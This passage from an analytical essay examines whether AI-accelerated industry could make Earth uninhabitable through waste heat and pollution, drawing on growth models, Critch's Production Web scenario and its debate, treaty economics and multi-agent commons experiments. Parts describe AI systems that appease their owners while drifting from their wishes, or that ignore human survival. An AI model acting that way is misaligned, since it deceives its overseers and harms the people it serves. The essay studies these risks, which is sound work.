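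Wells and reservoirs can have owners too. EcoResilience Initiative considered current groundwater pumping unsustainable, but noted that rain replaces surface water every year and that people could recycle and desalinate much more. Very large industries might compete with people for cooling water. If energy use grew to 100 times today's level, removing the heat by evaporation would take about 26,000 cubic kilometres of water a year, more than half the flow of all the world's rivers. Facilities on the coast could use seawater instead.

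Nobody can own a share of the oxygen outdoors, but the air holds about 1.2 million billion tonnes of it, and burning fossil fuels uses up only about 40 billion tonnes a year. At that rate, halving the supply would take 15,000 years, and the fuel would run out long before. Halving it would leave sea-level air with as little oxygen as the air at 5,500 metres, which is higher than any permanent town. EcoResilience Initiative argued that the supply would last hundreds of thousands of years if plants and plankton stopped producing oxygen.

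Sunlight is easier to lose, because landowners don't own the sky above their land. Smoke, dust or machines in orbit could dim the light over everyone's land. If solar collectors in space blocked 8% of the sunlight heading for Earth, the average temperature would fall by about 6°C, roughly to its level in the last ice age. The collectors would have to cover about 10 million square kilometres, the area of Canada, and at 20% efficiency they would supply more than 100 times today's energy use. Collectors in ordinary orbits would be between Earth and the Sun only part of the time, so it would take more of them to block as much light.

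Gases and long-lived chemicals spread to everyone, unlike poisons that stay in one place, where an owner can avoid the contaminated site or filter the well. Even a small amount may do serious harm. In the 1980s, factories made about a million tonnes a year of chlorofluorocarbons, the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. This was enough to thin the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. By comparison, the world's energy use released more than 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*. A chemical industry that ignored its effects on people could therefore be dangerous while still quite small.

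Rich people can escape some heat by buying land further north, but they can't stop that land from warming. Most people live where the average annual temperature is between about 13°C and 27°C. *An Economist's Ode to the Forests and the Sea* (Naudé, 2025) cites an estimate that climate change has already left about 9% of humanity outside this range, and that 2.7°C of warming by 2100 could leave about a third outside it. People can live outside this range, so the estimate measures hardship rather than uninhabitability.

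| Condition | What damages it | Can an owner secure a portion? | How much activity ruin would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Greenhouse gases, waste heat | No, though some places start cooler | Waste heat from about 500 times today's energy use for 6°C of warming, or less with feedbacks |
| Sunlight at the ground | Smoke, dust, collectors in space | No, the sky is shared | Blocking about 8% of sunlight for an ice age |
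| Oxygen | Burning fuel, loss of plants and plankton | Only indoors | About 15,000 years of today's burning to halve it |
| Fresh water | Overuse, pollution, demand for cooling | Yes, with wells, guards and desalination | Varies by region; rain renews the supply |
| Farmland | Building, erosion, salt | Yes, though crops still need the shared climate | About 100 times today's energy use, if it all came from solar panels on land |
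| Freedom from toxins | Chemical waste, long-lived gases | Partly, with filters and distance | Depends on the chemical; possibly a million tonnes a year or less |

EcoResilience Initiative concluded that ecological collapse poses no serious risk of human extinction. It roughly estimates that humans need at most 100,000 species for bare survival, about 1% of the total, and that losing the rest would take about 7,000 years at current extinction rates. This is a good argument that today's economy is not about to make Earth uninhabitable, but it is less reassuring about a much faster economy. Damage that takes 7,000 years at a constant rate takes only about 12 years if the rate doubles every year. The group also expects people to notice shortages and switch to alternatives, but an AI has no reason to respond to a failing harvest if it doesn't eat.

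### Waste heat

Almost all the energy that people use ends up as heat, however clean its source. A car's motion turns into heat in its brakes and tyres, and a computer's electricity warms the room. The physicist Tom Murphy explains on his blog, Do the Math, that Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it into space. The planet warms until it radiates as much energy as it receives. Winds and ocean currents spread the heat around, so an owner can't cool their own share of the climate the way they can cool a building.

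The world used 655 exajoules of energy in 2025, according to an IEA figure reported in Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026). That is an average of 20.8 terawatts (trillion watts). Spread over Earth's surface of 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, the resulting heat is about 0.04 watts per square metre. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) gives the same result from 2022 data and compares it with the 2.7 watts per square metre that human greenhouse gases add, which is almost 70 times as much.

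Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.9 watts per square metre. For waste heat to match that, energy use would have to reach

3.9 × 5.1 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.0 × 10¹⁵ watts

This is about 2,000 terawatts, or roughly 100 times today's energy use. At 2% growth a year, energy use would reach that level in about 230 years. If it doubled every year, it would get there in less than seven years, because seven doublings multiply it by 128.

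Balbi and Lingam, who study the conditions for life on other planets, used a simple formula to turn watts into degrees. A planet's radiation rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so the warming is

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q / ((1 − A) × S))^(1/4) − 1]

Here T₀ is Earth's average temperature without the waste heat, 288 kelvin (about 15°C), and Q is the waste heat per square metre. S is the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre, and A is the fraction of that sunlight Earth reflects, about 0.3. They tested the formula on the 1.2 watts per square metre an earlier study projected for the continental United States and western Europe in 2100. The formula gave 0.36°C of warming, a little below the 0.44°C to 0.54°C in that study's more detailed climate simulations.

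They then took three danger points from earlier research. A rapid rise of 6°C might be enough for biodiversity to collapse worldwide. At 12°C, heat stress could make large areas uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. At 42°C, Earth could enter a "moist greenhouse" state, in which it loses much of its water. Putting these temperatures into the formula gives the energy use that each would take:

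| Warming | Waste heat per square metre | World energy use | Multiple of today's use | Time if use doubles yearly | Time at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2°C | 3.9 watts | 2,000 terawatts | 100 | 6.6 years | 230 years |
| 6°C | 20 watts | 10,400 terawatts | 500 | 9 years | 314 years |
| 12°C | 42 watts | 21,500 terawatts | 1,000 | 10 years | 351 years |
| 42°C | 172 watts | 88,000 terawatts | 4,200 | 12 years | 422 years |

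The formula probably underestimates the warming. It gives 1.2°C for 3.9 watts per square metre, which is about the extra heating from doubled carbon dioxide. Climate scientists expect about 3°C from that doubling, because warmer air holds more water vapour and melting ice exposes darker ground. If waste heat set off the same feedbacks, warming would reach 6°C at about 200 times today's energy use instead of 500.

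Even the higher figure gives people little more time than the toy model does. If the limit were 500 times the initial output instead of ten times, industry that doubled every year everywhere would reach it in 9 years instead of 3.3. A single polluter that started with 1% of the world's industry would take almost 16 years instead of ten.

The amount of heat that industry adds depends on its energy source. Coal, oil, gas and nuclear fuel release energy that would otherwise have stayed stored. Wind, hydroelectric and tidal power use energy already moving through the environment, so they add little or no heat directly. However, Balbi and Lingam doubted that these sources could supply an economy that kept growing exponentially.

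*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) also counts solar power as safe, because it only redirects sunlight that Earth receives anyway. But panels on bright ground absorb sunlight that the ground would have reflected. Suppose a panel turns 20% of the sunlight into electricity and reflects 10%, and the ground beneath it used to reflect 30%. Earth now absorbs an extra 20% of that sunlight, so the panel adds one watt of heat for every watt of electricity. A nuclear plant with an efficiency of one third adds three watts. Over forest or sea that reflected 10% or less, the panel adds no heat. According to the formula, covering the whole planet with perfectly black panels would warm it by about 27°C. Power beamed down from collectors in space would add heat much as nuclear power does.

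Burning fossil fuels does far more damage through carbon dioxide than through heat. The concentration of carbon dioxide in the air is now about 425 parts per million and rising by about 2.5 a year. At that rate, it would take roughly 54 years to reach 560, twice the level before industrialisation. If emissions doubled every year, it would take little more than five years. Carbon dioxide also stays in the air for centuries unless someone removes it, whereas machines stop producing waste heat when they are switched off.

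Data centres are far below this scale. They used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. This was about 1.7% of the 28,600 terawatt-hours that the world used, a total from the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust* (2026). Data centres drew an average of 0.055 terawatts, which adds about 0.0001 watts per square metre to Earth's heat. They would have to grow about 36,000-fold to match the warming effect of doubled carbon dioxide. Their electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, and at that rate, growing 36,000-fold would take 67 years. The IEA expects their use to roughly double by 2030, to 950 terawatt-hours. If AI makes Earth too hot through waste heat, it will probably do so by running factories and power plants as well as computers.

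### How fast industry could grow

World energy demand grew by 2% in 2024 and 1.3% in 2025, according to the IEA. If it kept growing by 1.3% a year, a hundredfold increase would take about 350 years, which is plenty of time to change course. Waste heat is an urgent danger only if AI makes industry grow much faster than it ever has.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make industry grow much faster. AGI here means AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. Binder does not think current systems are close to this, but he expects AGI to be able to operate robots, which could then build more robots and factories. Workers are the one input that today's factories cannot manufacture. If robots could do their work, an economy could put most of its output into building more robots and factories.

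To estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow, Binder used the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He applied the mathematician John von Neumann's method for calculating the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand. Assuming no new technology, he found that a fully automated economy using American production methods could double its output about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If it put only half of its output back into growth, it would double every 20 months.

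The start would be slower, because the world has few autonomous robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. If all energy use followed this schedule and then doubled every year, it would reach 100 times today's level in under 11 years. If it then doubled every two years instead, reaching that level would take about 15 years.

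Binder expects the climate to limit the use of fossil fuels before coal and gas run short. An economy without them could run on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants, but at today's costs it would take closer to two years than one to double. Doubling every two years means growing by 41% a year, which suggests that the toy model's gap between harmful and harmless industry was realistic. New technology could close that gap, and solar panels may well become cheap enough to make coal a bad investment. Until then, an actor that doesn't care about the climate can grow faster by burning fossil fuels.

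Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimated a similar starting speed in *The Industrial Explosion*, a self-described rough research note for the research organisation Forethought. US manufacturing produces about $2.60 of value a year for every $5.40 of physical capital it uses, which suggests that factories could reproduce themselves in about two years. They thought superhuman AI management could cut this to a year or less. As a check, they estimated how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its own cost. Their first estimate was five months, which rose to about a year once they counted the cost of building new factories quickly and the savings from cheap AI labour. One passage in their appendix gives a longer initial doubling time of a few years.

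They also expect growth to speed up, because each doubling would make robots cheaper to build. They estimate that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. At a typical figure of three, the first three doublings would take a year each, the next three six months each, and the three after that three months each. If energy use kept pace, it would reach 500 times today's level in a little over five years. They guess that the doubling time might eventually fall to days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. This is the weakest part of their argument, because a growing number of robots would need new power stations, which animals do not.

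Davidson and Hadshar expect energy to limit this growth. They don't expect raw materials to limit it, because industry has always found substitutes or better ways to mine. In their example, 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could run 100 trillion humanoid robots, which would use 10,000 terawatts. If nuclear plants with an efficiency of one third supplied that much electricity, they would release about 30,000 terawatts of heat, enough to warm Earth by about 16°C under Balbi and Lingam's formula. Davidson and Hadshar wrote that Earth would become uninhabitable if it produced significantly more energy than it receives from the sun. Under the formula, the danger begins at a much smaller scale, since waste heat equal to only an eighth of the sunlight reaching Earth would warm it by 12°C.

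Growth will probably be slower, at least at first. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that robot production doubles about every three years on average, and concludes that output cannot rise much above this trend until new factories open. A shortage of precision gears limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, though this is 30 times current production and Epoch AI expects the limit to rise. If energy use doubled every three years, a hundredfold increase would take about 20 years.

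The IEA is more sceptical about energy. It estimated that economic growth from AI would raise world energy demand by only 1% to 4% in 2035, partly because it expects AI to help most in knowledge-based services that use little energy. It also described shortages of chips, gas turbines and grid connections. The forecast is sensible for AI as an office tool, but it doesn't cover robots that build robots, so it is weak evidence on whether Binder is right about what would follow AGI.

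Murphy's *Limits to economic growth* (2022) calculated that if energy use kept growing by 2.3% a year, waste heat would bring Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. He meant this to show that growth has to stop, and thought it implausible that the economy would ever grow large enough for waste heat to matter. He expected energy use to peak, possibly within decades, as fossil fuels ran down and the human population stopped growing. Solar or nuclear power could weaken the first reason, and robots would weaken the second because they could replace human workers.

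Murphy is surely right that growth must end. It could end because materials, customers or energy run out, because people or AIs decide to stop, or because the planet has become too hot for people. His argument does not show that one of the other causes must end growth before the planet gets that hot.

### What machines need from the environment

Some of the environmental damage that machines cause also harms the machines. Chips have to stay cool, and the IEA compares the heat from one rack of AI servers to the output of 30 gas boilers. Solar panels produce less power under smoky skies, salt and acid corrode metal, and storms and floods damage buildings. In the early years, an AI running these machines would also need people. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to direct human workers before robots replace them, and an owner who depends on human workers has a reason to keep them alive.

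Damage to machines protects people only if the machines fail first, and in rising heat they probably would not. The best possible efficiency of an engine or power plant that runs on heat is

1 − (temperature of the surroundings ÷ temperature of the heat source)

with both temperatures in kelvin. A plant with a heat source at 800 kelvin could convert at most 64% of its heat at today's average temperature. If Earth warmed by 12°C, the maximum would fall to 62.5%, a loss of about one fortieth of the plant's output. At 42°C of warming it would still be almost 59%. Cooling computers would become more expensive, but chips already run at temperatures that would kill a person.

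Machines don't breathe oxygen, and it rusts iron, so an AI might even prefer air without it, although removing so much would be an enormous job for a small benefit. Dust would darken the sky and reduce the power from solar panels on the ground. The owner of an industry that depended on those panels would therefore have a strong reason to keep the air clear, but would have much less reason if the industry ran on nuclear power.

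As Earth warmed, industry could also move into space, where it would no longer heat the planet. Zhu and Zhu point out that this would be difficult because a vacuum carries no heat away by contact, so large computing centres in orbit would need radiators of several square kilometres. A power plant on the ground would lose only a fortieth of its output if the planet warmed by 12°C. If warming were the only reason to leave, industry would probably stay on Earth until long after people could no longer live there.

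## Whether AIs aligned with their owners would still ruin the planet

An AI that doesn't need air has little reason to stop polluting while its machines still run, but an AI that serves people has a reason to stop because its owners need a habitable planet. That may not be enough, since no owner can protect a shared atmosphere alone.

In *Can goodness compete?*, a public talk in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated two problems that he thought people often confuse. In the first, competition leaves everyone worse off than they could have been. For example, two countries may both build huge arsenals when both would rather have small ones and spend the savings elsewhere. Nobody wants this result, so an agreement can fix it. In the second, some values have a competitive advantage over others. His example was "locusts", agents that want only to grow and to consume resources as fast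 as possible. A locust will not agree to stop consuming resources, because consuming them is its goal.

If every AI serves people who need a habitable Earth, only the first problem remains. (An AI that is indifferent to the planet is not a locust either, since it might hold back in exchange for something.) Carlsmith was optimistic that coordination could prevent many problems of the first kind, though he admitted that coordination is hard to achieve in practice.

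### The Production Web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, describes how ordinary companies could make Earth unfit for people. Critch called this story the Production Web.

The scenario begins with software that helps managers make decisions and soon becomes good enough to replace them. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies in materials, property, construction and power trade increasingly with each other, because they close deals faster. Robots and software replace almost all their workers, who receive generous retirement packages. The companies switch from bank money to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Nobody can show a court that the companies do any harm, because their goods are plentiful and cheap. Even their own boards can't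 tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them. By the time people are sure, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out until humans can no longer survive.

Critch's argument rests mainly on his story ending the same way when he changes the details. In a second version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, the banks automate and keep up with the companies, but some countries loosen their rules to attract business and their economies boom. Stricter countries then have to loosen theirs or lose importance. A fourth version takes little more than a year to get going and ends with factories that build factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day, far faster than the yearly doubling Binder calculated for an automated economy.

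Critch calls what these versions have in common a robust agent-agnostic process. "Robust" means the process recovers from disturbances, and "agent-agnostic" means it doesn't depend on who carries out each step. He compares it to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If someone wanders off, they soon rejoin the others, and the group arrives no matter who walks in front. In the Production Web, competitive pressure to produce keeps the process going, because a company that slows down loses business to a faster one.

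This suggests two interventions: making sure that every AI has a strong preference against harming humanity, and reducing the competitive pressure. Critch's post describes both as valuable and "arguably necessary". In the toy model, reforming one of 100 polluting blocs would postpone the loss of a habitable Earth by about five days.

### Why an aligned company would let its owners suffocate

Christiano objected in the comments on Critch's post that the companies in the story don't seem aligned at all. If their AIs were trying to benefit the shareholders, and food or oxygen were running short, they would put as much effort into securing those as they now put into building factories. He also asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain the danger to the board. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, also thought the management software was not aligned with its users.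 She added that people with aligned AIs could ask those AIs to design more cooperative ones.

Critch replied that the board would already have given up the meetings. At first, the automated chief executive meets with the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to act without them. It may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement. Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, may even make one harder to reach.

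They also disagreed about what counts as aligned. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree, because small shortfalls add up. If each of a million decisions keeps 99.99% of what the owner cares about, and the losses multiply, practically nothing is left. That calculation assumes that nobody notices and corrects the losses, but the board met for that purpose. Christiano considered it a standard example of misalignment when an AI keeps its owner happy from day to day while drifting further from what the owner really wants.

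He has the stronger argument about the story. An AI that knowingly helps to suffocate its owners without telling them is not trying to do what they want. But an aligned AI could explain everything to the board and still recommend building more factories, because closing the company's own factories would not save anyone while other companies kept theirs running.

In this case of the toy model, people's AIs run all 100 blocs. If 99 owners build only harmless industry, the remaining owner can expand harmful industry for almost ten years and stop just short of the planetary limit. That owner then has about 15% of the world's output, and people can still live on Earth. If two owners try this, they must stop after nine years with about 11% each. If all 100 do, they must stop after 3.3 years, and nobody's share has changed. Each owner would therefore like to be the only one expanding harmful industry.

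This game is less dangerous than the one against an indifferent AI, because every owner wants the total to stay under the limit. Any owner who could save the planet by stopping would do so. The planet is lost only if several owners wait too long for each other to stop, or if they misjudge the limit.

Critch's story also depends on cooperation between producers, which this one does not. He suggested that the parts of each society that care only about production might cooperate so well that they overwhelm the rest. Christiano didn't see why they would. In his example, an American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with Chinese rivals would do worse than one that charged for them, so competition would weed it out. This seems right, but rival factories don't have to cooperate to ruin the planet by heating the atmosphere they share.

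### Whether governments would step in

Carl Shulman, who also studies the risks of advanced AI, argued in the same comments that a few great powers would stop the process. He put the world's yearly output at more than $130 trillion, with more than $20 trillion from the United States, more than $40 trillion from the United States, its NATO allies and Japan combined, and more than $14 trillion from China. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and they have avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons. Honest and highly capable AI advisers would tell their leaders that everyone was going to die, including the leaders. The powers would be few enough to strike a bargain, and they could slow down a great deal and still stay ahead of everyone else.

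By Shulman's figures, the two blocs have only just over 40% of the world economy, so they would still have to persuade or force the rest to join them. He noted that they hold a larger share of AI and computing. He also acknowledged that the situation could change if AI let small companies and countries match the great powers before those powers could stop them.

Critch then asked Shulman for a probability and gave his own: at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would keep loosening control over their technology until it caused human extinction, and at most about a 3% chance that a single system would take over the world. Both figures were well below his estimates of three years earlier, because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss such dangers and governments were putting more pressure on technology companies. Shulman gave no number. He said that the United States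 and China might well wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't.

Another commenter suggested that leaders might hand over military decisions to AIs that are honest but bad at bargaining, and that a war could start before anyone could intervene. Shulman answered that an AI powerful enough for that role should also be able to forecast and report that risk. His answer applies even better to industrial damage, which takes years and is fairly easy to predict.

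Shulman's argument is weakest where it calls the danger "imminent". He expected governments to respond as they have to nuclear weapons, with more urgency than they have shown over the climate. But if harmful industry doubled every year, it would be at only an eighth of the planetary limit three years before reaching it, and at half the limit one year before. For most of that time, the danger would look more like climate change than a nuclear threat. Leaders would have to act on a forecast while their economies were booming.

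*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, gives another reason to doubt that governments would step in. It argues that states and markets serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. If AIs gradually took over these roles, the institutions would have less reason to look after citizens, even if no AI tried to seize power. Losing economic influence also makes it harder for people to defend their political influence, and vice versa.

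Ryan Greenblatt replied that he still doubted this would happen if people had already solved alignment for individual AIs without much competitive disadvantage. He pointed to Kosoy's and Christiano's objections to Critch. Carlsmith thought the worry was clearest when stated as the possibility that good values may put people at a competitive disadvantage even after aligning AI no longer does.

The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* is stronger for wages and votes than for air. A government that no longer needs its citizens' taxes may neglect their schools, but its leaders still need breathable air. They would have to believe they could survive in some private refuge before they would neglect the atmosphere in the same way.

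### What restraint would cost

Christiano also doubted that people would fall far behind their competitors by looking after themselves. He considered an owner who saves 95% of their income and spends the rest on living well, while others save 99%. He estimated that this owner's share would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

The exact figure depends on how saving turns into growth. If everyone earns the same return and reinvests what they save, wealth grows at a rate proportional to the savings rate. When the others have grown 10,000-fold, the owner's share has been multiplied by

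10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

This is a fall of 31%. If people instead spend 1% or 5% of everything they *own* each time the economy doubles, the fall is 42%, which is closer to Christiano's estimate. Either way, the loss is small for so much growth. In the first model, the owner's share would halve only after the economy grew 28-million-fold. Christiano added that keeping people safe and comfortable would cost very little in such a rich economy, so the real loss could be smaller.

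This is a good answer to the worry that competition will starve people, but clean air, unlike food, is shared. An owner who spends 4% more on food gets all the food, while an owner with 1% of the world's industry who stops polluting gets only the five extra days, which everyone else gets too.

Clean industry could also cost much more than food. At the toy model's growth rates, an owner who builds only harmless industry grows about 219-fold while the others grow 10,000-fold, so that owner's share falls by 98%. An owner who saved only 58% of income while everyone else saved 99% would lose as much of their share.

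If clean industry could grow 96% as fast as dirty industry, the loss would be the same 31% as in the savings example, and many owners might accept it. How much an owner loses by holding back therefore depends mostly on technology, but also on who else holds back. If all the owners switch to harmless industry together, nobody's share falls, and the world economy still grows by half every year. They would be giving up very little to keep the planet habitable, but they can only do this by agreement.

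Christiano thought competition was most likely to do harm through war or a race to claim resources in space. He recognised that agreements might be necessary, and thought people should consider what treaties they or their aligned AIs would try to arrange.

### Treaties that enforce themselves

There is no world government to force countries to keep treaties, so economists ask which treaties members would keep out of self-interest. In 1994, the economist Scott Barrett called an agreement self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

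In the simplest version of his model, all the parties are alike. Each unit of restraint, such as a tonne of pollution avoided, is worth 1 to every party. Making q units costs a party q²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last. A party acting alone makes one unit, because a second would cost it 1.5 and bring it only 1. Treaty members take each other's benefits into account, so each member of a treaty with k members makes k units.

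If a member leaves, it goes back to making one unit, and each of the others cuts back from k units to k − 1. It saves a lot of money and loses only a little of the benefit. Comparing its payoff before and after shows that it prefers to stay only if

(k − 1)(k − 3) ≤ 0

A treaty is self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving, only if it has three members or fewer, however many parties there are in the world. If 100 parties each act alone, their total restraint is 100 units. The best self-enforcing treaty has three members and raises the total to 106. If all 100 parties took each other's benefits into account, the total would be 10,000.

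Barrett concluded more generally that a treaty can attract many members if it requires little more than they would do anyway, but few if it would make a big difference. This is discouraging for owners who all need the same atmosphere.

However, the model assumes that harm grows gradually with pollution, whereas it can jump when pollution crosses a planetary limit. When the total is just below the limit, one more factory could ruin the planet for everyone, including its owner. Each party then benefits from restraint as long as the others keep to their quotas. Barrett later found that a known limit can make cooperation much easier, provided that the losses from staying below it are small compared with those from the catastrophe, but that uncertainty about the limit brings back the temptation to cheat. He and Astrid Dannenberg tested this in 2012 with groups of ten people playing for money.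 The groups usually avoided the catastrophe when they knew the exact limit, but usually failed when they knew only a range.

The owners would know only roughly how much energy use would warm Earth by 6°C, because the estimates with and without climate feedbacks differ by a factor of 2.5. An owner who wanted to keep growing would have a reason to believe the higher estimate. Better climate science, which capable AIs could presumably provide, would therefore make an agreement easier to keep as well as to design.

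Barrett's model also gives members only a mild way to punish one that leaves. Advanced AIs might be able to inspect each other's programs, or make commitments they can't break. Those abilities could support a much larger treaty, but they would also let an AI commit to being the last to stop.

### The ozone layer and the climate

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best example of a treaty that protected a shared atmosphere. Every country eventually joined, and they phased out about 99% of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

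The United States had an unusually strong reason to join the treaty. In the late 1980s, its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting these chemicals would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits, even if no other country did the same. The expected benefits came mainly from preventing deaths from skin cancer. Chemical companies could make substitutes at a reasonable cost. The treaty also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, so joining became more attractive as more countries joined. Richer countries set up a fund to help poorer ones pay for the change.

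Climate treaties have achieved much less. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for richer countries but had no effective penalty for breaking them. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. Almost every country joined the Paris Agreement of 2015, which lets each one choose its own target and sets no penalty for missing it. The United States has left it twice, and global emissions of carbon dioxide have continued to rise. This fits Barrett's conclusion that treaties with many members seldom demand much of them.

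A treaty to limit AI-run industry would be more like the climate treaties. Fossil fuels and heat-producing power plants are far more basic to an economy than refrigerants were, and acting alone achieves little. In the toy model, even a bloc with 40% of the world's industry that gave up polluting would delay the loss of a habitable Earth by only nine months. Trade restrictions might not be much of a deterrent, because the companies in the Production Web trade mainly with each other. But the prospect of their entire population dying within a decade, which few countries expect from climate change, should make governments try harder.

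Time could be the greater obstacle. Chemists first warned about the ozone layer in 1974. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and richer countries stopped making the main chemicals in 1996. Even the 13 years from warning to treaty are longer than Earth stays habitable in the toy model with a single polluter, and longer than energy use would take to grow a hundredfold on Binder's schedule. AIs could draft and check a treaty much faster than diplomats, but people would still have to accept it before the factories were too big to close.

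### Experiments with AI agents

Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents can agree to protect something they share. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GovSim, a simulation in which five agents run by the same language model share a resource for 12 months. In one scenario, the agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch, the agents see each other's catches and talk, and the remaining stock then doubles, up to 100 tons. The group can therefore catch 50 tons a month indefinitely, but if the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. In another scenario, the agents own factories on a river, and every pallet of goods they make pollutes 1% of the water.

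GPT-4o did best of the 15 models. Its agents kept the resource going for the full 12 months in 53.3% of runs. Most of the smaller models used it up almost at once. The agents did better with the fish than with the polluted river, perhaps because with the river they had to keep track of both water and goods. When the researchers added a newcomer who cared only about its own profit to a group of four GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell to 33.3%. Agents that couldn't talk overused the resource by 22% more. Reminding agents of what would happen if everyone took too much helped them survive four months longer on average.

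These models are long out of date, and the failures partly reflected poor reasoning. When the researchers asked single agents how much to take, even the best chose a sustainable amount no more than 30% of the time. Piatti and colleagues also acknowledged that real resources are more complicated and real groups larger and more varied. GovSim gives every agent the same role and the same right to take from the pool, as *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out, while countries and companies are rarely so equal.

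More recent models can still fail when they can't talk to each other. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, put four copies of a model in charge of four electricity users with a common energy reserve. They told each agent to keep its own supply running and said nothing about preserving the reserve. When demand was no higher than the reserve's maximum refill rate, the agents kept the reserve healthy. When demand was 20% above that rate, they drained it below its most productive level within five to seven rounds and later faced shortages themselves.

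The agents could have avoided this by using less. The researchers calculated that four purely self-interested users who gave reasonable weight to the future would have preserved the reserve. The agents apparently failed their owners by being short-sighted. A more capable AI might not make the same mistake, which supports Christiano's view that much of this danger disappears with better alignment.

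A different problem arises when there are many AIs. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied AI assistants acting for users. Three models wrote strategies for simple games and then turned them into computer programs. Half of the instructions asked for a strategy that served the group, and half for one that served the user. The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever instructions were earning other users the most.

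In a game about a renewable resource, users playing through AI assistants achieved 91% of the best possible result in groups of four but 15% in groups of 64, where most users gave their assistants selfish instructions. Another game resembled the planetary limit because a disaster struck unless at least half of the players contributed to preventing it. Results in that game fell from 57% in groups of four to 23% in groups of 64. The assistants did roughly what their users asked, so better alignment with each user would not have fixed the result.

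These findings agree with Barrett's model and with Shulman's reason for optimism, that only a handful of powers would need to make a deal. Four governments that control most of the world's industry may well be able to protect the planet, but thousands of companies that can each build factories that double every year probably can't unless someone enforces an agreement. Willis and colleagues warned that their results indicate risks and are not precise predictions. The researchers used small, cheap models, and their players were anonymous, could not communicate and had only two choices in each round.

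Institutions can help agents that are able to talk. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, found that electing leaders made groups of agents survive 128.6% longer and raised a measure of their welfare by 55.4%. The leaders could only set an agenda and persuade, because each agent still decided how much to take.

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, had five agents share a fishery for 12 rounds. Any agent that couldn't get enough fish dropped out permanently. The agents could pass binding laws by majority vote. These laws were short programs that could change catch limits, impose fines, move fish between accounts or expel a member. When there was enough fish for everyone, the proportion of runs in which the group lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved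 rose from 52.5% without laws to 75% with them. This increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

When the fishery could not feed all five agents, laws raised the success rate only from zero to 2.5%. The agents proposed expelling members, which would have reduced the demand for fish, but voted against it. Across all the runs with ordinary voting, only 1.6% of the proposals that would visibly expel a named agent became law. In a separate test with a single fixed law, 8% of votes were in favour when the ballot named the agent who would have to leave at once, and 55% when the expulsion would happen only in a later round.

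Giving the agents a common fund of 100 units at the start raised the success rate in the poor fishery to 27.5%. With the fund, the agents hardly ever tried to expel anyone, and in ten of the 40 runs all five survived. Letting the models reason for longer, without a fund, produced the same success rate, but every success involved expelling someone.

A fish shortage is an imperfect model of a shared atmosphere, since closing a factory need not starve its owner. But limiting harmful industry also forces a group to decide who gives something up. The Montreal Protocol used a fund to make that decision easier, much as Rehm's agents did. Owners who could be paid to close their factories would have less reason to vote against the limit.

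## Paying AIs that do not need a habitable Earth to spare it

An AI that does not need a habitable Earth won't limit its pollution for its own sake, but it might do so for a payment. A paperclip maker, for example, can always use more energy and metal, so people could offer it those. If they are willing to offer more than it loses by polluting less, both sides can gain from a deal.

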